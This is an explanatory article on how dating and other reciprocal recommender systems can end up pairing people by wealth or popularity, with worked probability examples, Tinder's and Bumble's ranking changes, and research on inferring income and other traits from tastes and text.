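# How systems that match people can come to pair them by popularity or wealth without being told to

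## How do services decide which people to show to each other?

A reciprocal recommender is a computer system that recommends people to each other and succeeds only if both sides accept. Dating services are the best-known example, but recruitment sites, which pair applicants with employers, also need both sides to agree. A large service has far more members than anyone could look through, so software chooses which people each member sees and in what order. The company gives the software a measurable goal, such as increasing the number of pairs who like each other, and the software searches for an ordering that achieves it. That ordering can pair rich people with rich people, or popular people with popular people, although no engineer wrote a rule about wealth or popularity. Such a pattern is called an unintended pairing rule. It often takes the form of assortative matching, in which partners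 resemble each other in some trait or rank more than chance would produce. Couples who meet without software also tend to resemble each other, so working out what a recommender has added takes some care.

### Recommending people and recommending films

*Reciprocal Recommender Systems*, a survey by Palomares, Porcel and colleagues (2020), formally distinguishes reciprocal recommenders from ordinary ones. A film service estimates how much a user x would like each film and lists the films with the highest estimates. Only x's reaction determines whether a recommendation succeeds. Suggestions of whom to follow on Twitter work the same way, since the person followed need not do anything in return. A reciprocal recommender estimates both how much x would like another user y and how much y would like x, then combines the two estimates into one score for the pair.

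People also have limited time. A million viewers can watch the same film on the same evening, but if a dating service shows the same ten popular people to 1,000 users, each of the ten may receive 1,000 likes and leave most of them unanswered, while everyone else goes unseen. Palomares and colleagues list balancing users' popularity as one of the field's open problems. They also point out that two users who agree to connect may no longer be available to anyone else and may no longer need the service. A film service can still recommend the same film to other viewers and other films to the same viewer.

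### Three ways to score a pair

The simplest method measures how similar people's answers or tastes are. *Reciprocal Recommendation System for Online Dating* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2015), which used data from a large Chinese dating site, gives a typical formula. For a category such as occupation, two people score 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. For a number such as age, the score is 1 minus a fraction, which is the gap between the two people divided by the largest gap between any two users. If the largest gap is 49 years, users aged 24 and 25 score 48/49. The average score over all the attributes is the similarity. Comparing two users directly assumes that people seek partners like themselves. Xia and colleagues instead compared a candidate with the people the user had already messaged. The site's profiles recorded income range, education, and home and car ownership, as well as hobbies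 and smoking.

Collaborative filtering predicts what a person will like from the choices of people who chose similarly before, without needing a description of anyone. Xia and colleagues measured how similar two users' interests were by dividing the number of people both had messaged by the number either had messaged. If two men have written to three women between them, and only one of the women heard from both, their similarity is 1/3. To estimate whether a man will like a particular woman, the software can then average his similarity with the men who have already written to her. Applying the similarity measure to messages received shows which users attract the same people.

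Xia and colleagues tested both methods on the records of 200,000 users, who had sent around two million messages over two months. Collaborative filtering did much better than similarity of attributes at identifying the people a user had written to and heard back from. The test did not measure whether people got on after the reply. Collaborative filtering is also harder to use for new members, because they have no history of choices to work from.

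A desirability score is one number per person that estimates how much others in general want to be matched with them. The crudest version is the share of viewers who like a profile. A more refined one borrows from chess, where the physicist Arpad Elo devised a rating that changes after every game. For a player rated a who meets an opponent rated b, the expected result E lies between 0 and 1:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

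After the game, the rating moves in proportion to the surprise:

new a = a + K × (S − E)

Here S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the step (32 is a common choice in chess). A dating service can treat each viewing of a profile as a game that the profile's owner wins if the viewer likes it. If a person rated 1500 is shown to a viewer rated 1700, E is 0.24. A like raises the person's rating by 32 × 0.76 points, to about 1524, while a rejection lowers it by 32 × 0.24 points, to about 1492. A like from a viewer rated 1300 would have added only about 8 points, so a like from a more popular person raises a rating more.

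These methods differ in the kind of preference they can represent. Some preferences are shared by most people, so they rank candidates in roughly the same order for everyone. Economists call these "vertical" preferences. For example, nearly everyone might prefer a partner with a secure income. Individual preferences, which economists call "horizontal", differ from person to person. An opera lover may look for another opera lover, while someone else may find that passion tiresome. A desirability score can represent only shared preferences, because it gives a candidate the same number no matter who is looking. Matching people by similar tastes is better suited to individual preferences. Collaborative filtering picks up both kinds, because the data record a like in the same way whichever kind of preference led to it.

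### From two opinions to one score

The mutual-like probability is the estimated chance that two people, i and j, will each like the other:

P(i likes j) × P(j likes i)

If i would like j with probability 0.5 and j would like i with probability 0.1, the pair has a 5% chance of a mutual like. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that each person sees the other's profile, and the result is exact only if their decisions are independent given the information the model already has about both people.

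Not every service multiplies. Palomares and colleagues found that researchers often use some kind of average, and Xia and colleagues used the harmonic mean, which is 2 divided by the sum of the two reciprocals (1/p + 1/q). Two invented pairs show how much depends on the choice:

| Pair | One side's interest | The other side's interest | Ordinary average | Product | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
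| Lopsided | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Even | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The ordinary average ranks the lopsided pair first, the product ties them, and the harmonic mean ranks the even pair first. An engineer who picks one of these formulas is therefore partly deciding who meets whom. No single method works best for everyone, either. On the Chinese site, predictions for a man worked best when based on his own interest in the candidates, and predictions for a woman when based on the candidates' interest in her.

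None of these scores directly measures what people join a dating service to find. The aim is a good relationship. The target is the quantity that the software raises, such as likes or conversations. The features are the data used to make the prediction, such as age, distance, photographs and past likes. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for another, and a dating service may use proxies both as targets and as features. Likes can stand in for a good relationship, and a person's neighbourhood can stand in for income. Services use proxies for the aim partly because successful couples tend to leave, so the service can't see how their relationships turn out, whereas it can record a like within seconds. Whether any model can predict compatibility from such data is a separate and disputed question.

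### Tinder's ranking from 2016 to 2026

Tinder users swipe right on a profile to like it and left to reject it. In January 2016, Tinder's chief executive, Sean Rad, told Fast Company that the app gave each user a hidden desirability score, as The Next Web reported in *Tinder is secretly scoring your desirability and picking matches* (2016). People inside the company called it an "Elo score", according to the Fast Company article, which SiliconANGLE (2016) quoted. Rad insisted that the score was "not just how many people swipe right on you" and that many factors went into it (The Independent, *Tinder has a secret scoring system that shows how 'desirable' people are*). He did not give the formula, so nobody outside the company can say how closely it followed the Elo rating system used in chess.

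Later accounts disagree on how Tinder used its scores. According to *Tinder scraps desirability scores* (Mobile Marketing Magazine, 2019), the app showed users to others with similar scores. According to *Tinder Changes Algorithms and Removes 'Elo Scores'* (Global Dating Insights), a higher score moved a profile further up the stack. A service could do both, but the effects would differ. Showing high scorers first gives the most popular people more of everyone's attention, while grouping similar scores keeps people among others of their own rank.

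In March 2019 Tinder announced that it no longer relied on Elo, which it called "old news". According to a statement quoted in Engadget's *Tinder ditches its hidden desirability scores* (2019), its new system adjusted a user's potential matches every time someone liked or rejected that user's profile. Mobile Marketing Magazine doubted that much had changed and thought desirability still seemed to be the main factor. That doubt has some basis, because a Tinder help page that repeats the "old news" line still lists among the system's inputs how often other users like or reject a profile, the same data one would use to compute an Elo score.

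Tinder says on its help page that activity on the app is the most important factor. It also lists distance, interests, and how closely a profile's photographs resemble those a user has liked. Tinder adds that its algorithm "doesn't track social status, religion or ethnicity", but photographs and past likes can carry some of the same information, so these traits may still affect who sees whom.

Until July 2026, Tinder's recommendation systems balanced several objectives, including likes, retention and revenue. The company then merged them into one, as DatingNews reported in *Tinder Changed Its Algorithm to Favor Profiles Likely to Lead to Conversations* (2026). On 3 September its chief technology officer, Vinay Kuruvila, said that "the only objective that our machine learning algorithms optimize on is sparks". A Spark is a conversation that goes back and forth at least six times. Kuruvila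 told the Observer (2026) that Tinder regards it as a strong sign that a match could lead to a date. Tinder's owner, Match Group (2026), defines Sparks slightly differently for investors, as the number of users who have such conversations in a given week. On an earlier earnings call, Match Group described the measure as "a strong proxy for real connection".

A Spark is closer to the aim than a like, because two people have to keep it going. It is still a proxy, since it excludes two users who exchange phone numbers after three messages but includes two who chat for a week and never meet. Kuruvila's statement also doesn't specify which features Tinder uses to predict Sparks. A profile's past likes may well help, and the help page suggests that Tinder still uses them.

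Early figures showed the increase the company wanted. DatingNews reported that Sparks were 2% higher in August 2026 than a year before, after a 4% fall in the second quarter. But Match Group's chief executive, Spencer Rascoff, credited new social features as well as the recommendations, and the unified system had not yet reached all of Tinder's users. The figures therefore don't show how much of the change was due to the new target.

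### Matchmakers that interview their users

Several companies now collect a different kind of feature by having software interview people. In March 2026 Bumble announced an optional tool called Dates, which runs on the company's own AI model, Bee. It begins with a private conversation about values, relationship goals, communication style and lifestyle. When two people's answers align, the tool notifies both and summarises the reasons, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Bumble launches AI matchmaker to address widespread dating app burnout* (2026). By August Bumble was actively using Bee in matching, but the chief executive, Whitney Wolfe Herd, said that it was "not replacing the swipe", as NDTV Profit reported in *What Won't Be Replaced By AI?*. Some reports in the spring had said that Bumble was retiring the swipe in favour of Bee. Wolfe Herd also said that members who used Bee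 saw more relevant matches, but no figures accompanied the claim.

Known, a San Francisco start-up that launched its app in February 2026, relies on a voice interview to match people. One user told the Los Angeles Times that she talked to the app for roughly 15 minutes about her upbringing, personality, education and past relationships. Weeks later she received one match and a written summary of why the two might be compatible. He was not her type, and she did not want to pay the $15 fee to meet him. Known's chief executive, Celeste Amadon, argues that charging per date gives the company a reason to find people its users want to meet. If so, the company is aiming for paid first dates, which are closer to relationships than likes are but still not the same thing.

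Overtone, a dating service from Hinge founder Justin McLeod, has Match Group among its investors. It plans to build profiles from spoken interviews, offer only a few introductions, and open first in selected places in late 2026, Hindustan Times reported in *No profiles, no swiping*. McLeod promises users an explanation of each match. He also concedes that research has found that attraction can't be fully predicted, according to StartupCafe's *Fondatorul aplicației Hinge construiește un serviciu cu inteligență artificială pentru dating*.

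The public accounts of these products describe the interview and the introduction, but not how an interview becomes a score for a pair, whether past likes or a desirability score also count, or which outcome the model learns to predict. Bumble has said that later versions of Dates may ask members how a date went, which would give the model a target closer to the service's aim. The written reasons for an introduction do not show how pairs are ranked, since what two people have in common may not be what placed them above other pairs. *Would you trust AI to help find 'the one'?*, a May 2026 commentary in Business Standard, noted that nobody outside Bumble knew exactly how Bee would work, and warned that such a system could favour certain lifestyles and markers of class when it judges compatibility. An interview about upbringing and education, like Known's, would collect many such markers.

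## How can matching by taste turn into matching by wealth?

Operation Match, a computer dating service that started in the United States in 1965, asked customers about their social class and family income, according to Parsons (2021) in *Making Your Match*. The likes, photographs and interviews that dating apps use today don't measure wealth, but many tastes are slightly more common among the rich or among the poor. A service that pairs people who share many tastes will therefore tend to pair rich with rich and poor with poor, even if each taste is only weakly related to income.

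### Adding up weak clues

Suppose half of a service's users are rich and half are poor. The service records each user's answers to n yes/no questions about taste, such as whether they like skiing or a particular band, but doesn't record class. It recommends people who give the same answers as the user. To each question, 60% of the rich and 40% of the poor answer yes, so a guess at a user's class from one answer would be right 60% of the time, only a little better than a coin toss.

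Two people agree on a taste if both like the thing or neither does. The probability of agreement is:

same class: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

different classes: 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48

Now give a rich user two candidates, one rich and one poor. The system picks whichever candidate agrees with the user on more tastes and tosses a coin if they tie. A single taste helps the rich candidate only if that candidate agrees with the user and the poor one doesn't. If the user likes the thing, the probability of this is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and if the user doesn't, it is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. A rich user likes the thing 60% of the time, so overall:

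only the rich candidate agrees: 0.6 × 0.36 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.28

only the poor candidate agrees: 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24

In the remaining 48% of cases, both agree or neither does, and the taste makes no difference. Each taste therefore changes the rich candidate's lead by +1, −1 or 0. The average change is 0.28 − 0.24 = 0.04. The variance, which measures spread around that average, is 0.28 + 0.24 − 0.04² = 0.5184, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.72.

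Over n independent tastes, the average lead is 0.04n and the standard deviation is 0.72√n. When n is large, the lead roughly follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve, so the probability that the system picks the rich candidate is about

Φ(0.04n / 0.72√n) = Φ(√n / 18)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its centre. The calculation for a poor user is the mirror image and gives the same answer.

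| Number of tastes | Average lead of the same-class candidate | Standard deviation of the lead | Chance that the system picks the same-class candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 57% |
| 100 | 4 | 7.2 | 71% |
| 1,000 | 40 | 22.8 | 96% |

With ten tastes, the same-class candidate's average lead is small compared with differences due to chance. With a hundred tastes, the lead is ten times as large, but the chance differences are only about three times as large because chance agreements with one candidate partly cancel chance agreements with the other. The advantage of belonging to the same class doesn't cancel because it always favors the same candidate. More data therefore sorts people more strongly by class, even though each taste is still as weak a sign of class as before.

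A real service chooses from far more than two people, which strengthens the effect because the highest agreement counts come disproportionately from the group with the higher average.

Software can do better than counting agreements by measuring which tastes go together. In the example, half of all users like skiing, but 52% of those who like the band do, because a user who likes the band is slightly more likely to be rich. Every pair of tastes shows the same small excess. Given enough users, a program can detect this pattern and place everyone on a scale according to how many of these tastes they have. The scale isn't labeled as wealth, but it tracks wealth closely. Splitting users at the middle of the scale puts 73% of them on the same side as most of their class when there are ten tastes, and 98% when there are 100. Collaborative filtering uses patterns of this kind.

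### Overlapping tastes and competing factors

The result depends heavily on how strongly taste and wealth go together. If 55% of the rich and 45% of the poor held each taste, the gap in agreement would shrink from 0.04 to 0.01, and matching on 1,000 tastes would pick someone of the same class only 67% of the time.

The tastes must also be conditionally independent, meaning that within each class, liking one thing makes a person neither more nor less likely to like another. Real tastes often aren't independent in this way. Someone who likes skiing probably also likes mountain holidays and watches ski races, so the second and third answers add little information. Suppose the 1,000 questions came in 100 groups of ten, and everyone gave the same answer to all ten questions in a group. The system would then pick the same-class candidate 71% of the time, as if it had asked only 100 questions.

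Age, region and subculture also shape taste, and they may shape it more than wealth does. Suppose the service has another 1,000 questions about things that 70% of one age group and 30% of the other like, and that age and wealth are unrelated. Two people of the same age group agree on 58% of these questions, and two people of different age groups on 42%. This gap of 16 percentage points is four times the gap for wealth. If the system has to pair a rich user with either a rich candidate from the other age group or a poor candidate from the same one, it will nearly always choose the poor candidate.

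The system would sort people mainly by age, but within each age group it would sort them by wealth. When both candidates belong to the user's age group, the questions about age-related tastes add only noise, and the system still picks the rich candidate about 90% of the time. In practice, age and wealth are related because people's incomes tend to change as they get older, so sorting by one brings some sorting by the other.

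### How much taste reveals about income

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued in *Distinction* (1979) that taste follows social class, and that the dominant classes define what counts as good taste. In his account, people who share tastes, manners and possessions feel a common identity, while people who differ in these things find it harder to get on with and trust each other.

Bertrand and Kamenica (2020), in *Coming apart?*, measured how closely taste and income go together in the United States. They wanted to know whether the cultural gap between groups had grown, and they defined the gap as how accurately a computer could guess a person's group from his or her habits. Their largest source was a yearly market-research survey that ran from 1992 to 2016, with 15,000 to 22,000 respondents a year. It covered magazines, television programmes, films, and thousands of products and brands.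 For social attitudes, they used the long-running General Social Survey.

They called people rich if their household income was in the top quarter for their type of household, and poor if it was in the bottom quarter. They drew equal numbers from each group, so random guessing would be right half the time. They then trained three standard prediction methods on 70% of the people, combined the results, and tested the combination on the remaining 30%.

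A computer could identify a person's income group about 80% of the time from their magazines, television and films combined, and 85% to 89% of the time from their purchases and possessions. It was right about 75% of the time in 1976 and 77% in 2016 when it used social attitudes, but it had far fewer people to learn from in the attitudes survey, so the comparison with purchases isn't quite fair.

As in the worked example, single items were much less informative than many items combined. Knowing whether a person had seen *Jerry Maguire*, the most informative film in 1998, gave the right answer 58.7% of the time. The tenth most informative film that year gave it 52.7% of the time. Knowing whether a person used Grey Poupon mustard gave the right answer 61.5% of the time in 1992. The most informative brand in the whole period was the iPhone, at 69.8% in 2016.

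Real tastes fall far short of the example's assumptions. The survey asked roughly 1,000 questions about media each year, but just 17 independent tastes with a 60/40 split would have been enough for 80% accuracy. Most real tastes must therefore be much weaker clues than *Jerry Maguire*, or overlap a great deal, or both. The 96% in the table is for 1,000 good independent clues, so we shouldn't expect it from 1,000 real ones. Bertrand and Kamenica also left out the middle half of the income range, where people are harder to tell apart.

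Some of the strongest clues to income reflect people's means more than their tastes. In 1992, whether someone owned a built-in dishwasher identified their income group 72.2% of the time, but Bertrand and Kamenica note that poor people presumably lacked dishwashers because they couldn't afford them or had no room for them. They think differences in media and attitudes mostly reflect choice. A dating service may pick up both taste and wealth, since a photograph taken on a distant beach shows a liking for travel and the money to pay for it.

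The standard ways of adjusting income for household size make families with more children look poorer. A computer model that predicts income measured this way largely predicts who has children, so watching *SpongeBob SquarePants* becomes a sign of low income. Bertrand and Kamenica avoided this by comparing households of the same type. A matching system that only looks for similar people makes no such correction, so it might group parents with parents and sort by income only weakly.

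### What text and speech give away

A matchmaker that interviews its users works from text or speech rather than a list of tastes, and writing can contain signs of income. The survey *Poverty Mapping* (2026) reports that higher-income Twitter users write more formally and discuss politics and companies more often, while lower-income users use more interjections and informal expressions. It also cites a study in which people who wrote more about the future tended to have higher incomes, with a correlation of about 0.51.

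The closest parallel to a matchmaker's interview comes from Abdelgaber, Jahan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Assistant for Socioeconomic Empowerment Using Federated Learning*. They took interviews in which 1,408 older adults from the St. Louis area told their life stories, and divided the speakers into low, middle and high socioeconomic status based on household income, the speaker's education and the parents' education. One language model summarised each interview, and another, RoBERTa, learned to predict the speaker's group from the summary. RoBERTa achieved an F1 score of 0.87 out of a possible 1. F1 combines the share of a model's guesses that are right with the share of each group's members it finds.

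RoBERTa also classified 148 texts about student life from outside the project, and was right 76% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the low-status texts came from an earlier study and the others from Reddit, so the model could have succeeded partly by telling the two sources apart. Before training on the interviews, the researchers removed the interviewer's words and very common words, but a speaker who mentioned a job or a degree would still have given the model a direct clue. This makes little difference for matchmaking, because the software can use such clues whether or not the profile has a box for income.

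Even short texts with no such questions carry some information about their writers. In *Large language models predict cognition and education*, Wolfram (2025) analysed essays, typically about 250 words long, in which 11-year-old British children born in 1958 imagined their lives at 25. Wolfram used a language model to turn each essay into a list of numbers, added measures such as vocabulary and spelling errors, and predicted how much education the writer would have by 33. The essays accounted for 26% of the variation in education, compared with 12% for the parents' education. Wolfram also cites earlier research in which 240,000 admission essays to the University of California accounted for 16% of the variation in household income. An essay alone would be a poor guide to any one applicant's household income, but it can be combined with other weak clues to make a better guess.

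Income seems harder to infer than education when people aren't writing about themselves. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) tested whether people's traits could be inferred from the ads they were shown online. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed education correctly 51% of the time and human judges 34% of the time, but both did poorly on income.

Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, found that a model may be unable to infer even a person's education from a conversation. They gave Kimi K2.6 thousands of real conversations between people and chatbots, one at a time, and asked it to describe the person. It scored 33.0 on education, while random guessing would have scored 33.3. It did better than guessing on gender and English proficiency, but it often named the most common group. A single conversation about a controversial topic may contain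 very little about the person who wrote it, far less than a life-story interview.

The amount of text also matters. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can infer political alignment from online conversations*, found that language models guessed people's politics more accurately when the researchers combined several texts by the same person. They studied politics, not income, but the improvement is what we would expect from adding up weak clues. A service that keeps months of messages has much more text to combine than a chatbot has after one conversation.

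Speech may add further clues to class. Scientific American's *Americans Are Fast to Judge Social Class* describes an experiment in which 302 people judged speakers' social class from 90 seconds of talk that didn't mention their jobs or anything else explicit about class. Participants who heard the recordings judged more accurately than those who read transcripts. A voice interview could therefore give a model more information about class than the same answers typed into a form, if the model uses the sound as well as the words.

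### Why deleting the income field does not remove the information

Parsons reports that Tinder says it stores no information about income. Leaving income out of the data prevents software from reading it directly, but doesn't change how the remaining data relate to income.

The data in the worked example don't include income, but anyone who knew which tastes were typical of the rich could infer a user's class from the answers with little doubt. The odds that a user is rich start out even. Every yes multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and every no divides them by 1.5. A user who says yes to 55 questions out of 100 has ten more yeses than noes, so the odds of being rich are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. At 60 yeses, they are over 3,000 to 1.

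The sorting happens even if the service never calculates these odds. The service matches people by counting agreements and doesn't use class, so adding or deleting an income field in its database would not change any recommendation.

Deleting the most revealing tastes as well would weaken the sorting, but only slowly. If the service in the example deleted half of its 1,000 questions, it would still pick the same-class candidate 89% of the time. Bertrand and Kamenica had the same problem when predicting gender from purchases. After removing every item that on its own predicted gender correctly more than 75% of the time, they could still distinguish men from women almost perfectly.

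Real data don't always spread the information so evenly. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) built a system that infers personal attributes from a user's posts and records which posts led to each guess. They tested it on comments by 208 Reddit users, after removing comments that disclosed the answer directly. The system still guessed age correctly 81% of the time and sex 88%. For a typical user it relied on about 3% of the posts, and removing those reduced its success much more than removing the same number at random. A service could therefore make some progress by finding and removing strong clues. But Khan and colleagues tested only age and sex on real users, and clues to wealth may be more spread out.

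The argument applies equally to other traits that a service leaves out, such as ethnicity, on which the dating service Breeze held no data. Dasanaike (*Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, 2026) gave language models names from voter files in Florida and North Carolina and compared their guesses with the race that voters had stated. The best result was 84.7% correct, compared with 68.2% for an older statistical method that combines surnames with neighbourhoods.

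A system may be able to work out someone's income without that income affecting what it does. Neplenbroek and colleagues also asked three smaller language models for advice at the end of real conversations, including what salary a user should request. Where the advice differed significantly between social groups, the average salary recommendations for the two groups furthest apart differed by about $340. Recommendations in individual conversations could differ by as much as $20,000. The topic of the conversation predicted the advice much better than the person's social group did, although topics were partly proxies for groups.

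Whether a dating service matches people by wealth depends on how its software scores a pair. A rule that rewards shared tastes will use whatever information about wealth those tastes contain. A model that predicts likes will use that information only if wealth helps predict who likes whom, for example because users tend to prefer people with a similar way of life. The arithmetic shows only how couples who met online could come to have similar incomes, so data on couples is needed to measure how similar their incomes are.

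## Why does maximising mutual interest pair people of equal popularity?

Unlike matching by shared tastes, predicting likes requires no data about tastes. A service that predicts likes can sort people by popularity even if nobody wants a partner like themselves. It only has to aim for as many mutual likes as possible while giving each person one partner. Suppose the software knows the true chance of every like, so that prediction errors can't cause the sorting.

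### Four people and two ways to pair them

A tiny service has two men, Adam and Ben, and two women, Clara and Dana. Any woman who sees Adam's profile has an 80% chance of liking it, and any man who sees Clara's has the same chance of liking hers. For Ben's and Dana's profiles the chance is 20%. These preferences are entirely shared, since Ben is exactly as likely to like Clara as Adam is. Each person gets one partner, which leaves two ways to pair them. The expected numbers of mutual likes are:

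Adam with Clara, Ben with Dana: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68

Adam with Dana, Ben with Clara: 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32

Software that maximises mutual likes will pair the two popular people, Adam and Clara, because this more than doubles the expected total. Their chance of a mutual like is 64%, up from the 16% each would have with an unpopular partner. Ben and Dana are left with a 4% chance, down from the 16% each would have with a popular partner. Software set to make the lowest chance as high as possible would instead pair each popular person with an unpopular one.

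The result depends on how the software scores a pair:

| What the software adds up over the two pairs | Equal popularity | Unequal popularity | Pairing it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that both like each other | 0.68 | 0.32 | Equal |
| Harmonic mean of the two chances | 1.00 | 0.64 | Equal |
| Ordinary average of the two chances | 1.00 | 1.00 | Either |
| Chance that at least one likes the other | 1.32 | 1.68 | Unequal |

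The sorting comes from requiring both people to say yes. With the ordinary average, Clara's popularity adds the same amount to the total whoever her partner is, so both arrangements score the same. If one person's interest were enough, pairing Adam with Clara would use two popular people where either alone would probably attract a like.

Popular people may also be more selective. Suppose Adam and Clara like any given profile half as often as Ben and Dana do. Adam and Clara then have a 16% chance of a mutual like, Ben and Dana still have 4%, and each mixed pair has 8%. Pairing equals produces 0.20 mutual likes on average and mixing produces 0.16, so the software still pairs equals, but the advantage is smaller. If Adam and Clara liked profiles only a quarter as often as the others, both arrangements would produce the same average number of mutual likes.

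### Becker's theory of marriage

The same thing happens with other numbers. Let a and b be the chances that women like the more popular and the less popular man, and let c and d be the corresponding chances for the two women. The advantage of pairing equals is:

(ac + bd) − (ad + bc) = (a − b)(c − d)

Both brackets are positive, so their product, the advantage, is too. In the example it is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. On a service with thousands of members, the software can raise the total by swapping partners between any two couples in which the more popular man is paired with the less popular woman. The total can't rise further once the most popular man is paired with the most popular woman, the second most popular man with the second most popular woman, and so on.

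The economist Gary Becker published a more general result in his 1973 theory of marriage. According to the summary by Xie, Cheng and Zhou (2015) in *Assortative mating without assortative preference*, partners in a marriage market tend to resemble each other in traits that are complementary in producing what a household needs. Two traits are complementary if having more of one makes the other more useful. Popularity works this way when both people must agree. Replacing Dana with Clara raises Adam's chance of a mutual like by 48 percentage points but Ben's by only 12.

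Becker assumed that a couple could divide the gains from their marriage between them. Someone who gained a great deal from a particular partner could then offer that partner a larger share, and this competition would lead to the arrangement with the highest total. Dating software that maximises mutual likes reaches the arrangement directly, without members making such offers or anyone compensating Ben and Dana.

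### What happens without the limit of one partner

If the service can recommend the same person to any number of people, the software can choose each recommendation separately. Adam's best chance is with Clara (64%, against 16% with Dana), and so is Ben's (16%, against 4% with Dana). Both women's best chance is with Adam. The software therefore recommends Clara to both men, Adam to both women, and Ben and Dana to nobody. Popularity still decides the outcome, but now the most popular people get all the recommendations.

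Ben has a 16% chance with Clara if she looks at his profile, compared with 4% with Dana. But if the service sends Clara so many men that she looks at only one in five, chosen at random, his chance with her falls to 3.2%, which is lower than his chance with Dana.

The service can protect Clara by limiting how many men it sends her. It must then choose which men to send, and Adam is four times as likely as Ben to produce a mutual like with her. A limit meant to spread attention more evenly can therefore bring back the sorting by popularity.

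### Stable matching

People can also sort themselves without software that adds up likes. In 1962 the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley studied how to pair men and women in a stable matching, meaning one where no man and woman would both prefer each other to their partners. In the example, pairing Adam with Dana and Ben with Clara is unstable, because Adam and Clara would leave their partners for each other.

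Gale and Shapley also gave a procedure, called deferred acceptance, that always finds a stable matching. *Matching and Sorting in Online Dating* (Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Ariely, 2010) describes how it works. Each man proposes to the woman he likes best. Each woman holds the man she likes best among those who have proposed to her and rejects the others. Each rejected man then proposes to the next woman on his list, and a woman may drop the man she is holding if one she prefers proposes. This continues until no man has a proposal left to make.

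If everyone prefers the more popular person, Adam and Ben both propose to Clara. She keeps Adam and rejects Ben. Ben then proposes to Dana, who accepts him because Adam never asked her. Xie and colleagues explain why the same happens in a group of any size when everyone agrees on who is more desirable. The top-ranked man and woman choose each other, then the second-ranked man and woman do the same because they are the best of those left, and so on.

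The procedure uses only the order in which each person ranks the others. It therefore pairs Adam with Clara even though the ordinary average does not favour that pairing. If a service chose unequal pairs instead, Adam and Clara could still find each other by themselves. But individual preferences can change the outcome. If Adam and Dana both loved opera and each ranked the other first, the only stable matching would pair Adam with Dana and Ben with Clara.

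People who search for partners on their own can also arrive at a stable matching. Hitsch and colleagues draw on a 2003 model by the economist Hiroyuki Adachi, in which people meet one at a time and accept anyone above a personal minimum. As searching becomes easier, people can hold out for someone better, and the couples they form approach a stable matching. Adam can wait for Clara, but Ben gains nothing by waiting for a woman who will reject him.

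### Similar couples in simulations

Psychologists have long known that partners tend to be about equally good-looking. Hunt and colleagues (2015) cite correlations between partners' looks of 0.30 to 0.40, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A newer analysis of 52 years of data, reported by New Atlas, found a correlation of 0.39. In experiments, people tended to prefer the most attractive partner available, which counts against the explanation that they look for partners as attractive as themselves.

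The psychologists Kalick and Hamilton reconciled these findings in 1986 with a computer simulation. Even when everyone in the simulation wanted the most attractive partner they could get, the couples that formed were similar in looks. Everyone competed for the same partners, and a person's own looks limited who would accept them.

Xie and colleagues returned to the question with a simulated population of 5,000 men and 5,000 women. They gave each person a desirability score and made everyone prefer higher scores, so nobody wanted a similar partner as such. They then let people marry under four sets of rules and measured the correlation between husbands' and wives' scores. (Their article left out Kalick and Hamilton's work, and they added the reference in *Correction for Xie et al.* (2015).)

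| How people marry | Correlation between spouses |
|---|---|
| Everyone knows all candidates and ranks them by score | 1.00 |
| As above, but with random variation in each person's choices | 0.71 |
| Random pairs meet, and marry if both agree | 0.53 |
| As above, but people become less choosy as others marry | 0.44 |

In the random meetings, order alone can produce similar couples. Each person accepts a partner with a probability that depends only on the partner's score, and the chance that the pair marry is the product of the two probabilities. Under Xie and colleagues' settings, someone scoring one standard deviation above average has a 73% chance of being accepted, and someone one standard deviation below has about a 5% chance. Two such high scorers who meet therefore marry 53% of the time, and two such low scorers about 0.2% of the time.

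High scorers therefore marry early and leave the pool. The men and women who remain have lower scores, so later marriages are between lower scorers. Among 100 couples who had married at about the same time, Xie and colleagues found almost no correlation between spouses' scores until near the end of the process. The correlation appeared when they combined early and late marriages. If people become less choosy as others marry, low scorers don't have to wait as long, and the correlation falls to 0.44.

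This differs from the four-person example, although both multiply two chances. In the simulation, people meet at random, so at any given moment an accepted man's score is unrelated to the score of the woman who accepted him. Software that picks pairs to maximise the total sorts people by score immediately. A dating service also keeps gaining new members, so its pool wouldn't run down as it does in a simulation where nobody arrives, divorces or remarries.

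The simulations show that shared preferences can be enough to pair similar people, but not that real couples formed this way. The last correlation in the table is close to the 0.39 observed for looks, but Xie and colleagues simulated overall desirability rather than looks, and its size depends on how choosy they made the simulated people.

### Predicting real couples from first messages

Hitsch and colleagues started from the choices of 3,004 men and 2,783 women in Boston and San Diego who used a dating site during three and a half months in 2003. Users searched by age and location, read profiles, and wrote to anyone they liked. The company did not choose partners for them, so the data show how people sorted themselves before recommenders became common.

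The researchers could see which profiles each user had opened and whether the user had then written to that person. They assumed that users wrote to anyone they valued above a personal minimum. If U is how much a user values a candidate, based on the traits in the data, and c is the user's minimum, their model gives the probability of a first message as:

e^(U − c) / (1 + e^(U − c))

U included shared preferences, such as a liking for good looks, and differences between the two people, such as a gap in age or education. It also included combinations of ethnicity. Hitsch and colleagues estimated the weight of each trait from more than 400,000 decisions about whether to write.

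This method would give misleading results if plain users admired good-looking ones but didn't write to them because they expected no reply. Hitsch and colleagues found little sign of that. Users at every level of attractiveness were more likely to write to people with better-rated photographs, and accounting for the chance of a reply hardly changed the estimates.

Women gave a partner's income about twice as much weight as men did. A user's own income made little difference to this weight, so high and low earners mostly shared the preference for a high-income partner. But both sexes tended to prefer someone with a similar amount of schooling.

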